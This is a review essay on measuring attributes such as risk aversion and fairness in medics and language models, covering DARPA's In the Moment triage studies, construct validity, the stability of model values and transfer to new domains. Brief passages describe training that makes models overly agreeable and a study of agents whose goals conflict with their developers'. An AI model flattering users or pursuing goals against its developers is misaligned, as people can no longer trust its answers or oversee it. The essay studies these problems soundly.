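The 2026 simulation by Mohan and colleagues separated physicians' skill from their willingness to transfer patients, but their transfer thresholds still had no clear link with practice. Almost all the physicians the team interviewed had found the simulation realistic, and one praised it for "recreating the chaos" of an emergency department. Realism is therefore weak evidence that a score will predict conduct. The team suspects that the simulation made transfers too easy by offering 25 treatments and tests, where earlier versions had offered 250. This is plausible,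 because a physician who would transfer a patient with one click may keep the same patient if the transfer takes an hour of phone calls.

### Real electric shocks

Few researchers can observe real decisions about who gets hurt. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, approximated such a decision using mice. They first asked 208 students how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person for several in ten hypothetical dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of the students each entered a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter said that five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to shock a single mouse in the other cage instead. No mouse actually received a shock. A separate group of 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

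Of the students who only read about the choice, 34% said they would not press the button, while 16% of those who faced the mice did not press it. Support for sacrifice in the ten dilemmas predicted the imagined choice (odds ratio 2.14). For the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not significantly different from 1, the value for no link. The students' scores for empathy and psychopathic traits did not predict the real choice either.

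However, a non-significant result can still be compatible with a sizeable effect. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the real choice from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. Only about 31 students refused to press the button, so there was little variation to predict. Evans and Brandt tested whether the link was weaker for the real choice than for the imagined one and found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, that the study was too small to settle this. But they maintain that the real-choice group alone gave 97% power to detect an effect as strong as 2.14. That figure is hard to reconcile with such a wide interval.

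The students may also not have fully believed the setup. On average, they were 55% certain that no shocks would follow, but Bostyn and colleagues found the same results after excluding those who were completely certain.

The dilemma scores did predict how the students felt. Those who approved more of sacrifice felt less doubt about their decision and less discomfort, and if they pressed the button, they pressed it faster. This fits Webber's view of a trait as an inclination that other inclinations can outweigh, so a score could measure a real disposition and still poorly predict what someone does under pressure.

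*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes two larger studies in which 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive painful shocks or to shock a third person instead. The people at risk were working with the researchers, but the shocks were real. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did, so the conclusion that such answers have little predictive value now looks too strong.

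Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched, mainly to spread the harm more evenly. Someone who shocks the third person in the first round and lets the other two receive shocks in the second leaves each of the three with one shock. If the choices are scored separately, only the first looks utilitarian. The participant might then seem to have no stable disposition, even though a single concern for fairness explains both choices.

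*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) explains why such choices are hard to interpret. A researcher who classifies someone's reasoning from one answer has to assume that people reason only about consequences or about forbidden acts, that a given kind of reasoning always leads to the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. People who want to share the harm break the first assumption. The paper applies the same criticism to process dissociation. A person who tries to produce the best outcome but picks the wrong option by mistake gets a lower score for concern about outcomes.

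### The first In the Moment trust studies

In the Moment's researchers studied trust after Cohn's team found clusters of decision styles among ten participants. Thirty-two military and civilian clinicians answered probes on volume of life and quality of life. They then saw decisions by anonymous decision-makers, which they did not know were AI systems, and rated how much they trusted each one and how willing they would be to delegate to it. Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust for either attribute.

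The third study, which introduced the injury severity scores and shorter scenarios, also showed participants the options that the decision-maker had rejected. This time, alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent. The study changed several things at once, so it is unclear what produced the improvement. Seeing the rejected options may have mattered most, because without them participants could not easily tell what a decision-maker had given up.

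The team changed how it scored the answers because the results for quality of life were disappointing. Previously, experts had assigned each option a fixed score. The new method used a larger group of people who had answered both simple trade-off questions and the realistic probes. From their answers, the team estimated how likely someone with a given attribute score was to choose each option, and used this to estimate other participants' scores. When the team reanalysed the same study with the new method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both quality of life and volume of life.

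There are good reasons for the new method. Experts can misjudge which option a person who cares about quality of life would choose, and a badly scored test can hide a real link. But the team developed the method after seeing that quality of life had performed poorly, and tested it on the same participants. Researchers who try several reasonable scoring methods are more likely to find a significant result by chance. With three independent attempts and no real effect, the probability of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold is

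1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

This figure is only a rough guide because attempts on the same data are not independent. Also, if a team keeps a scoring method because it predicts trust, the link with trust is no longer separate evidence that the scores are right. Fixing the method in advance and applying it to new participants would avoid this problem. Until someone does this, the result for quality of life is best treated as a promising hypothesis.

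### Military medics and virtual reality

McVay and colleagues presented a stronger evaluation, partly because its participants resemble the intended users. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. The participants answered probes on merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, and search or stay. The team then showed them decisions from an AI system aligned with a target close to their own scores, one aligned with a very different target, and an unaligned baseline.

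| Comparison | Result | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment on one attribute and trust | r = 0.22 | 189 |
| Alignment on several attributes and trust | r = 0.23 | 256 |
| Alignment and preference for the aligned system over the baseline | Odds ratio 2.75 | 256 |
| Choices of the aligned system over the baseline | 85% | Not stated |

A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variance in trust ratings. This is compatible with an 85% preference for the aligned system, because medics may differ in how generously they rate overall. Suppose that this generosity has a standard deviation of one point, and that every medic rates the aligned system half a point above the baseline. The correlation between type of system and trust is then about 0.24, but every medic chooses the aligned system when forced to pick one.

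The 85% is still hard to interpret. Medics may have preferred the aligned system to the baseline because it was more decisive or consistent, not because it matched them personally. Also offering each medic a system aligned with a different medic would help separate these explanations. If medics chose that system over the baseline 80% of the time, personal alignment would account for little of the preference.

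Almost everyone may also trust decision-makers with certain attributes. In the 22-country study of COVID-19 dilemmas, people generally placed more trust in leaders who endorsed impartial beneficence. If most medics dislike favouritism, they will distrust a system high in affiliation focus, and alignment will predict trust in the analysis even if the medics are reacting only to the favouritism. To rule this out, researchers could check whether the few medics who do favour their own unit trust that system more than an impartial one.

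McVay and colleagues also report that attribute scores predict behaviour in an open-world virtual reality exercise, where participants move around and decide more freely. They list effects on the order of treatment, evacuation, casualty tagging, proximity and responses to threats. This may be the programme's most important result for validity, because it concerns what medics do rather than whom they trust, but they give no effect sizes. A correlation of 0.1 would be of little use for aligning a model with an individual, while 0.5 would be impressive for a short test.

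Each score should also predict the behaviour it relates to. For example, a medic's personal safety score should predict how she responds to a threat, and her merit focus score should predict whether she treats the attacker last. Four attributes and five kinds of behaviour give 20 possible links, and we would expect about one to pass the 5% threshold by chance if none were real. A few links that the team predicted in advance would be more convincing than a long list found afterwards. Virtual reality is still a simulation, and Mohan's physicians made very different decisions at work than in simulation.

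### Trust among people with no training

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for the same programme with 263 civilians who had no medical or triage training. Each participant made a triage decision and then rated a synthetic decision-maker who faced a similar case with different injuries and other details. Alignment was 1 if the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant and 0 if it made the opposite one.

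Participants gave higher trust ratings to decision-makers who chose as they had (odds ratio 1.87). The correlation between similarity and trust was 0.15 among the 218 people recruited through Reddit and 0.22 among the 45 recruited through Amazon's MTurk. However, the trust survey included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's own, so some of the correlation may reflect perceived similarity rather than trust.

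Smith and colleagues also varied whether participants saw explanations. Their estimates do not support their conclusion that explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI. Compared with explanations hidden behind a button, having no explanation lowered the odds of higher trust by 36% among people who disagreed with the AI and by about 10% among those who agreed. Neither effect was clearly different from zero, nor was the difference between them.

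Other publications from the programme add less independent support than you would expect from their number. Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025) describe their validation modestly in *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*. A later journal paper has a more confident title, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025). Amy Summerville and Alice Leung, who both co-wrote the conference paper, also worked on McVay's evaluation, and all five of Cohn's team co-wrote the pilot. A replication by researchers outside the programme would add more support than another paper from within it.

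### Whether trust validates an attribute

These results arguably support the attributes. Cronbach and Meehl would count a confirmed prediction in favour of a construct, and the theory behind the programme predicts that people trust those who share their values. If a medic's answers about one group of casualties help predict whom she will trust with another group, the score probably measures something that matters to her. The blind ratings in Cohn's studies also make it unlikely that attitudes to AI explain the results.

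A serious weakness of the argument is that people may trust anyone who chooses as they do, whatever the reason. Smith and colleagues measured no attributes, yet found a link with trust about as strong as McVay's. Suppose, for example, that some participants tend to treat whichever casualty the scenario mentions first, and researchers score this as "first-mention focus". A system with a high score would agree with these participants more often, so they would probably trust it more, but this would not show that first-mention focus was one of their values.

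The same thing could happen with a real attribute that has the wrong name. If a probe on "continuing care" actually measures beliefs about what people deserve, a system with a matching score will still make the choices the medic prefers, and she will still trust it. No one would notice the mistake until the two motives led to different choices.

Researchers could separate these explanations with a model such as

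trust = a + b × (share of choices in common) + c × (attribute match)

If people care only about agreement, c should be zero. The two measures overlap heavily when every probe targets the attribute, so researchers would have to separate them. For instance, two systems could each agree with a medic on 15 of 20 decisions. The first would disagree with her on five decisions where the attribute is relevant, such as whether to treat a comrade first, and the second on five where it is not, such as which of two similar splints to use. Both sets of five would need to seem equally important, since people may forgive a disagreement about splints simply because it hardly matters. If medics still trusted the second system more, that would be much better evidence that the attribute itself affects trust.

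Delegation is even less direct evidence, because a person can sensibly delegate to someone with different values. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person weighs an agent's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. Trusting an agent with every problem requires nearly identical values, but trusting it in one context may not.

Sam, the less skilled medic from the aid post example, considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless evacuation. He evacuates all 1,000 patients, 800 of them needlessly. A system with Ruth's skill that weighted the two errors equally would evacuate only the patients it classified as serious. It would miss 10 cases and evacuate 40 patients needlessly. By Sam's values, those errors are as bad as 10 × 9 + 40 = 130 needless evacuations, compared with 800 for his own decisions. Sam should therefore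 delegate to the system, even though its weighting of the errors differs from his by a factor of nine.

In Lee's experiment with a simplified triage task, participants never delegated to a collaborator whose goals differed from theirs. But even if medics care a great deal about shared goals, their delegation decisions would not show whether an attribute score had measured those goals correctly.

In the Moment's trust and delegation studies also asked participants to imagine handing over control. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recommends recording when people transfer control to an AI during a task, as well as asking how much they trust it, because stated trust and behavior may differ. The mouse experiment gives some reason for concern, since answers to hypothetical dilemmas clearly predicted only the hypothetical choice. A medic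 might likewise prefer the aligned system in a hypothetical scenario but take back control as soon as a real patient began to deteriorate.

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) reply to the mouse study that few people ever face a trolley-like decision, but everyone judges those who do. Similarly, an attribute score might predict which decisions a medic approves of even if it poorly predicts how she acts. Her approval may even be the better target for an AI system. A physician who keeps too many severely injured patients because transfers are exhausting to arrange would hardly want a system to copy her. DARPA's *In the Moment* page describes the programme as investigating "the impact of alignment on delegation", and the trust results are directly relevant to that question. They are much weaker support for Cohn's description of attributes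 as stable traits that shape how people decide.

The programme's evidence also comes entirely from triage. Kitware limits its claim about trust to "medical triage scenarios", and McVay's presentation lists cyber defence as future research. A medic's trust in a system that treats casualties in the order she would doesn't show whether she would let it allocate boats in a flood.

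## What it means for a language model to have an attribute

A person with high risk aversion is more cautious than most other people. The phrase's meaning is less clear for a language model, which has no obvious comparison group and may become less cautious when someone edits one sentence of its prompt.

### A factor that describes a group

Psychologists find general factors by comparing people. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that such a factor describes how the members of a population differ, and need not describe what goes on inside any of them. Height works the same way within a person as it does between people, so Einstein in platform shoes could reach the same shelves as a taller man. Nobody has shown that intelligence works this way. When Einstein works out the next number in a series, he uses perception, memory and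 a guess about the rule, and "general intelligence" is not a further step. Borsboom and colleagues also cite simulations in which a model with one or two factors fitted the group's data very well, even though most individuals had a different structure from the group.

So the general factor that Frey and colleagues found does not imply that each person has a single internal trait that determines how much risk they take, and it implies even less about a language model.

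A score on such a factor is also relative. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, notes that a score of 1 on a standard scale means only that about 84% of the population scores lower. A person's score can fall to 0 because they change or because everyone else improves. The ranking by Sun and colleagues is relative in the same way. Grok 4 was the most cautious of six models in triage, but if developers released five models more cautious than Grok 4, it would rank sixth without changing any of its answers. An engineer would do better with a measure that does not depend on other models, such as how many expected survivors a model gives up to make the outcome less variable.

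Models have one advantage as research subjects. To test whether a factor describes an individual, researchers would have to ask that person the same question many times and erase the memory of earlier answers each time, which Borsboom and colleagues call "intermediate brainwashing." They consider this impossible with people, but starting a new conversation with a model comes close.

### Which population?

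Researchers who want to measure an attribute by comparing cases have to decide what to compare.

| What varies | What a high score on caution means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | More cautious than other models | Models may hardly differ |
| The version | More cautious than earlier releases | Providers may change a model without notice |
| The prompt | More cautious under this wording | The result depends on which wordings researchers try |
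| The sample | More cautious on this run | The difference may be pure chance |

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares models to look for factors behind their benchmark scores. This makes sense for mathematical reasoning, where some models are much better than others, but it may not work for values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on Reddit posts asking for advice. Each option expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. The researchers calculated how often each model chose each of ten values, and these profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. The models had clear priorities, but there was almost no variation between models for a factor to explain.

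People's profiles varied far more, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this variation is noise, because each person answered only about 107 scenarios. If someone's true rate of choosing a value is 10%, the estimate from 107 answers has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a point for 15,000 answers. The average profile of the 47 people correlated 0.99 with the models' average profile. A model can therefore match the average person almost perfectly but match a particular medic poorly.

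Another mistake, which Lin (2027) warns against in *From Prompts to Constructs*, is to treat 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants. In an invented example, a model picks the cautious option in 600 of 1,000 runs of one prompt, so the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. But if five equally reasonable wordings give rates of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the standard error of the average across wordings is about 7 points. The second figure is closer to what an engineer needs to know about the model, because the first describes only one prompt.

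### Default, prompted and trained attributes

A language model may choose cautiously by default, because a prompt tells it to, or because engineers trained it to. The choices can look identical, but predictions about later choices depend on the cause. Caution that comes from a prompt may disappear when someone deletes the instruction, while caution that comes from training should remain, at least in situations like those in the training data.

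Hu and colleagues' accuracy scores measure prompted attributes, so they are weak evidence of how fair a model is without an instruction. But leaving the instruction out doesn't guarantee an accurate measure of the model's default. Lin notes that if the prompt doesn't make the task clear, a model may calculate expected values when the researcher wanted to measure risk aversion. A very detailed prompt, however, may measure only whether the model follows instructions.

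Two kinds of prompt can give different results. Huang and colleagues asked four models to pick the action that best fitted a given value, and the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. When told to act as a person who held the value strongly, every model became less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, at 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for achievement. Huang and colleagues interpret this as resistance to role-play. But the models may have been playing the role sensibly, because a person who cares a lot about achievement might still put a sick child before a promotion. In that case, the first prompt would measure knowledge of the value's label, while the second would come closer to measuring imitation of a person.

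The researchers also report that accuracy fell by up to 10% on questions a model had answered correctly under the first prompt. This figure is hard to interpret because accuracy on those questions started at 100% and could not rise.

To show that training gave a model an attribute, researchers need to compare the model before and after training, without mentioning the attribute in either test. They also need to test it on new kinds of question. A model that has learned from 500 written triage probes to treat patients alike may have learned to be impartial, or it may have learned which phrases usually mark the fair option in those probes. Swapping the phrases between options would help distinguish these possibilities.

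Training can give a model accidental tendencies. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and Lin describes evidence that this can make models too agreeable. An overly agreeable model may agree both that it is an extrovert and that it is an introvert. A model may also be cautious because most of the text it learned from is cautious. These tendencies can be very stable without being the attribute the researcher had in mind.

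### What three validity frameworks demand

Lin's framework covers both what a score means and whether the researcher's change to the prompt caused the change in the answers. The evidence required depends on the claim. A hospital that uses a model to sort patients' notes only has to check that the sorting is accurate across different prompts. The claim that the model is risk averse requires evidence that its answers measure risk aversion. To claim that it decides as a particular group of medics would, researchers must also show that it reproduces the medics' distribution of choices, even when the format and task change. The claim that the model reveals how medics think is the most demanding, because similar choices can come from different processes.

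The claim that a language model has the alignment DARPA wants is of the third kind, so it needs the human comparison that Hu and colleagues left for future work.

Lin also recommends replacing human constructs with computational analogues, which keep a construct's role in explaining behaviour without assuming a human mechanism. This seems sensible for risk aversion, which researchers can define by the trade-offs a model makes. It is less clearly sensible for continuing care, because a medic's reason for staying with a patient affects what else she is likely to do. Models' answers to human questionnaires often lack the expected structure, but Lin describes a study that largely recovered the usual structure of human values from models' free-form text, so some failures may come from the questionnaire format.

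*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) starts from the problem, also present in triage, that the questions have no correct answer. Economists face this problem when they ask people how much they value clean rivers. They cannot check a stated value against a market price, but they can check whether it responds to the right things. Support for a policy should fall as its cost rises, and people should value a policy that delivers more at least as much as one that delivers less.

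Alexander and Kling gave six models a survey about water quality and asked them to advise a household how to vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at a tax of $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000. When asked directly for the most the household should pay, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. For the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, support fell to 0% and 8% at $3,000. These two also passed every other coherence test that the researchers could score. Alexander and Kling say that passing doesn't establish that a model's answers are correct, and the two models valued clean water at about four and six times what real households did.

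Similar tests would be easy to write for triage. If a model has a high target for volume of life, adding a survivor to one option should never make the model less likely to choose it. Changing the patients' names should make no difference. If a model fails these tests, its volume of life score is not usable, whatever its average. Researchers would still need to try cases where a simple rule and the attribute lead to different choices, because a model that passes might only be following the rule.

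The third framework is about test design. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the target precisely, measuring its parts separately and choosing questions that represent the whole range of relevant tasks. By these standards, the fairness attribute in Hu and colleagues' dataset needs a separate score for each kind of favouritism. However, most of the reviewed benchmarks test abilities, and a test could follow all this advice without establishing whether the model has a stable attribute.

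### Evidence of stability

The newest models are very stable on some tasks, such as choosing between bets with stated odds. Evidence that their moral values are stable is more mixed.

Huang and colleagues also gave their ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about values. The correlation between declared values and the values expressed in scenario choices was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Each correlation is across only ten values, so the 95% confidence interval for 0.32 is roughly −0.4 to 0.8. The gap between models and people is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference, and the link between declared and expressed values could be absent or strong.

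The figures also appear to compare group averages, so they may not show whether individuals act on their declared values. If nearly everyone picked the kind option in family disputes because it was the obvious thing to do, the average choices would differ from the average questionnaire answers, even if people who valued tradition more than others also chose the traditional option more often.

The models' choices varied by subject, with relationships and everyday ethics forming one cluster and careers, finance and education forming another. This is some evidence that a model's values in one area may not predict its values in another. But the posts also differ, and a question about a marriage may offer more appealing ways to be benevolent than one about a pension. All ten models showed much the same pattern, which suggests a shared shift rather than a change in how the models compare with one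 another. None of the five categories covered triage, disasters or war.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report moral inconsistency of up to 78%. They gave three small open models four scenarios, with three prompts for each of three schools of ethics, and looked for contradictions between pairs of answers. The 78% comes from a single scenario, about lying to a mother with dementia, in which seven of nine pairs of answers to duty-based prompts contradicted each other. Duty-based prompts averaged 25% across all four scenarios. The paper gives averages of 22% for utilitarian prompts and 14% for virtue-based prompts, but its figures for the individual scenarios average about 19% and 8%.

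Even the lower figures probably overstate the inconsistency. One dementia prompt calls the lie a violation of the duty to be truthful, and another says telling the truth puts a rule before the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both then ask, "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to lying in the first and to telling the truth in the second. The researchers also count two answers as conflicting when one says the right choice depends on motives and consequences and the other says it depends on weighing honesty against harm, which most readers would see as a difference in emphasis. The study is better evidence that models adopt the considerations a prompt mentions than that they contradict themselves.

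*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. If a model judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disobedience, it should also judge disloyalty worse than disobedience. Otherwise no ranking can describe its choices. The paper illustrates this with military targets, but the test questions were about everyday wrongs, such as cheating at cards or ignoring a curfew. Five models compared violations of seven moral principles in 60 sets of 21 choices, with reasoning switched off.

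A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets. In only eight sets, the model favoured the higher-ranked violation with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. A mixture of several rankings fitted 13 sets. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The choices were still more structured than these low counts suggest, because random pairwise choices among seven items would form a ranking only about 0.24% of the time. The structure may come from differences in how serious the violations were rather than from moral principles, because each set had only one example per principle.

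Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets and found a neat ranking for four of the five models, but they call this ranking an artefact. An invented example shows how this can happen. Its figures are the probabilities that a model judges the first violation worse.

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Reversed order | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
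| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Both orders produce a circle, but the average gives the ranking A, B, C, so an engineer who looked only at the average would think the model was consistent.

Averaging can still be useful when a model has a real preference but also a habit of picking the first option, because averaging over both orders of the options can cancel the habit and reveal the preference. To test whether an averaged ranking describes the model or only the calculation, researchers can check whether a ranking averaged over five sets of vignettes correctly predicts choices in a sixth.

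### Can a designer simply stipulate the attribute?

An engineer might object that a tool's attributes are whatever its designer says they are, just as a thermostat's target temperature is whatever someone sets it to. On this view, if a hospital defines fairness as a lottery between equally sick patients, then that is what fairness means for its system, and there is no further fact to investigate.

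A clear stipulation settles what the target means and avoids many arguments about whether models have values, but it doesn't guarantee that the model meets the target, just as a thermostat set to 20 degrees can leave a room at 17. If the hospital's system chooses the first patient on the list in 620 of 1,000 supposed lotteries, it isn't fair by the hospital's own definition, and only a test would reveal this. Alexander and Kling make a related point about advisers. A person willing to pay less for a better policy than for a worse one might have odd preferences, but a model that recommends this to a household has made a mistake.

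Stipulations also leave gaps. A designer who asks for "the greatest net benefit" may not have decided between saving more people and saving more years of life, so the model has to settle the question in a way nobody chose. A designer also cannot stipulate what a medic values. If the system is meant to decide as she would, the designer can choose its target, but has to measure the medic's values to know whether that target is right.

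## When moving an attribute to a new domain is well defined

Suppose a medic scored 0.7 out of 1 on risk aversion in triage, and an engineer has built an assistant to match her. She asks it whether to lend a friend $1,000. The engineer could tell the assistant to be risk averse about the loan, just as he did for triage. He could set its target for risk aversion to her triage score of 0.7. Or he could train it on triage decisions and hope it becomes equally cautious about loans.

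Reusing the instruction works if its words still favour some options over others. Reusing the score means claiming that the medic would be cautious about loans to a particular degree. Relying on training means predicting how the model will behave, which the engineer can test without asking the medic anything. One of these can hold when another fails. For example, a model might follow "be risk averse" sensibly when it advises on loans, even though the medic herself lends freely.

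### The argument against copying a score

The score is the hardest of these to move, for the following reasons:

1. A triage score can guide advice about loans only if something fixes which loan decisions show the same level of risk aversion.
2. Only a shared construct, measured on a comparable scale in both domains, can fix this.
3. The evidence for such a construct is missing or partial.
4. So a triage score has no definite meaning for loans, or only a partly definite one.

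The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the third statement is about evidence and the conclusion is about meaning. If medics do have a single level of risk aversion that works the same way everywhere, her 0.7 already has a definite meaning for loans. A safer conclusion is that nobody can yet say what the score means for loans. An engineer who has to build the assistant now is in much the same position under either conclusion.

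It seems that something has to fix the mapping, which is easy to overlook because software will supply one that nobody chose. Suppose a model rates each option for risk aversion, and the software picks the option rated closest to 0.7. If the model rates lending everything at 0.2, lending half at 0.6 and lending nothing at 0.95, the medic should lend half. If it rates them at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.75, she should lend nothing. Neither set of ratings is wrong, because nobody has decided how cautious it is to lend half.

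It is unclear even whether risk aversion would make a medic more or less likely to lend money to a friend. Lending risks her money and refusing risks the friendship, so if she dreads losing friends, her risk aversion might make her lend more readily than other people.

### Three ways to interpret 0.7

The claim that only a shared construct can fix the mapping is easier to challenge, because the designer can stipulate a mapping. For example, 0.7 could mean "lend only if the chance of repayment is at least 70%". If the friend has an 80% chance of repaying, the medic should lend the full $1,000. Or 0.7 could mean "hold back 70% of the amount", in which case she should lend $300. Both rules are definite, and neither needs evidence of a shared construct. But a designer who picks one learns nothing about the medic and can't claim that she would decide this way. Stipulation suits a bank that wants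 a fixed lending policy better than an assistant that is supposed to imitate someone.

Another reply is that researchers can predict choices in one domain from choices in another without a shared construct, much as insurers predict accidents from a driver's age. Suppose several hundred medics answer both triage and loan questions. Their triage scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so our medic is one standard deviation more cautious than average. When a friend asks for $1,000, they lend $600 on average, with a standard deviation of $250. If caution in the two domains has a correlation of r, the best linear prediction for her is

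predicted loan = 600 − r × 250 × (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.2

With r = 0.17, the average correlation between risk measures in Bagaïni and colleagues' synthesis, we would predict that she lends about $560. This prediction doesn't require us to decide which choices show the same level of risk aversion. It would be just as good if the correlation arose only because cautious medics were older and had more dependants.

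Prediction is therefore an exception to the argument, but weak evidence limits its usefulness. If loans are roughly normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval runs from about $75 to more than the full $1,000. The engineer would lose very little by ignoring her score and using the average. The formula may also fail for medics in another country, whereas a shared construct would give some reason to expect it to hold there.

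The remaining reply is that the engineer only has to preserve her rank. Since she is one standard deviation more cautious than other medics in triage, the assistant could treat her as one standard deviation more cautious about loans, and advise her to lend $350. This avoids the need for a comparable scale, but it works only if people mostly keep their rank. When scores in both domains are in standard deviations, the expected squared errors are

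copying a person's rank: 2(1 − r)

using the average for everyone: 1

Copying ranks is therefore better than ignoring the scores only when r is above 0.5. With r = 0.17, the typical error is about $320 if the engineer copies ranks and $250 if he gives everyone the average. Copying ranks would be slightly better for the two kinds of disability insurance, where Alcoa employees' choices correlated at 0.59, but worse for most pairs of risk measures.

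| How the engineer interprets 0.7 | Advice to the medic | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chance of repayment | Lend $1,000 | The designer's decision |
| Share of the money to hold back | Lend $300 | The designer's decision |
| Predictor of her loans | Lend $560 | Data on medics who answered both kinds of question |
| Rank among medics | Lend $350 | A correlation above 0.5 |

So the argument is too strong as stated, but a weaker version holds. We can infer something about a person's loan decisions from a triage score only to the extent that data on people who made both kinds of decision link the two. If the link is moderate, the transfer is partly defined, because the engineer would know that the medic is probably more cautious than average but not by how much. If researchers have to ask hundreds of medics about loans to establish the link, it would usually be easier to ask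 this medic a dozen questions about loans.

### What carries over in practice

Some attribute instructions are hard to reuse because they are about medicine. Ten of the twelve attribute prompts in *DecisionFlow* refer to military triage or military medicine. The other two, for high fairness and high moral desert, refer to medical questions.

Deleting the word "military" would help with some of these prompts but not others. The prompt for high risk aversion, which favours less variable outcomes, makes sense for loans. High fairness means judging people by medical need and urgency, which gives no guidance about lending to a friend who wants to repair a car. High continuing care concerns patients already under treatment. An engineer could replace "patients" with "friends who already owe you money", but that would be a new definition that might not capture what made medics stay with their patients.

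*DecisionFlow* also covers farming and investment. Its method has a model list the relevant facts, weight them and calculate which option scores highest. With GPT-4o, it chose the most profitable crop in about 77% of 120 problems and the best stock in about 65% of another 120. These results show that the method can work outside medicine, but they don't test whether an attribute can be moved to a new domain, because the problems have no target for fairness or risk aversion.

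Few-shot regression, in which a model sees a few scored examples before it rates the options, makes the dependence on the new domain explicit. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this on moral questions and chatbot answers. For each question, the software finds five similar examples that together cover every score level, and these examples largely determine what a score of 0.7 means. If the software had only triage examples, it could still retrieve five of them for a question about a loan and produce a score.

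The same number can also come from different kinds of label. For the moral questions, three annotators wrote a moral rule relevant to each answer, noted which values the rule involved, and judged whether the answer agreed with it. Adams and colleagues counted agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and anything else as 0, then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. An answer can score 0.67 on fairness because one annotator judged that it agreed with a rule involving fairness and the other two didn't think fairness was involved, so the score partly measures how far annotators agree. A medic's 0.7 in triage comes from her own choices and may not mean anything similar.

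Kitware describes supplying "domain-specific examples" for military triage, and its work in Phase II of In the Moment turned to cybersecurity, where the factors are confidentiality (keeping data from people who should not see it), integrity (keeping data correct) and availability (keeping systems usable). After a break-in, for instance, a security officer could disconnect a hospital's patient database to protect confidentiality, but doctors would then lose access to their patients' records. A medic's merit focus or affiliation focus gives no guidance on that choice, and her risk aversion gives none until someone decides whether the risk to avoid is the leak or the loss of access.

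Only the method of scoring options and matching them to a target has therefore moved to cybersecurity. The phase also has a goal of raising the preference for delegating to aligned systems from 60% to 85%. Reaching that goal would be good evidence for the method, but evidence for attribute transfer only if the targets came from the same people's triage scores. The mass casualty triage that DARPA (2023) originally planned for this phase would have tested the attributes more directly, because a medic can favour her own unit whether there are three casualties or thirty.

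### Training in one setting and testing in another

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether trained risk aversion spreads. They wanted AI agents to prefer modest, reliable payments to gambles for far greater resources, so that developers could afford to make deals even with agents whose goals conflicted with their own. They described the desired character in a short "constitution", with statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". It also gave an exact utility function for a gain or loss of x dollars:

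u(x) = −e^(−αx), with α = 0.01 per dollar

An agent with this function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38.

During training, each model responded to 960 open-ended situations, on subjects from personal finance to farming. A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt assessed the responses word by word, and training moved the model towards what the copy would have written. The main tests instead used menus of gambles with exact odds. Some replaced the agent's money with GPU hours (time on the processors that run AI), lives saved or a user's money.

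The table shows how often each model made the best choice under the utility function, before and after training. Each model's results use the constitution that worked best for it on the agent's own money.

| Model | Agent's money | GPU hours | Lives saved | User's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% → 91% | 23% → 81% | 15% → 15% | 21% → 26% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% → 86% | 19% → 75% | 16% → 32% | 23% → 57% |
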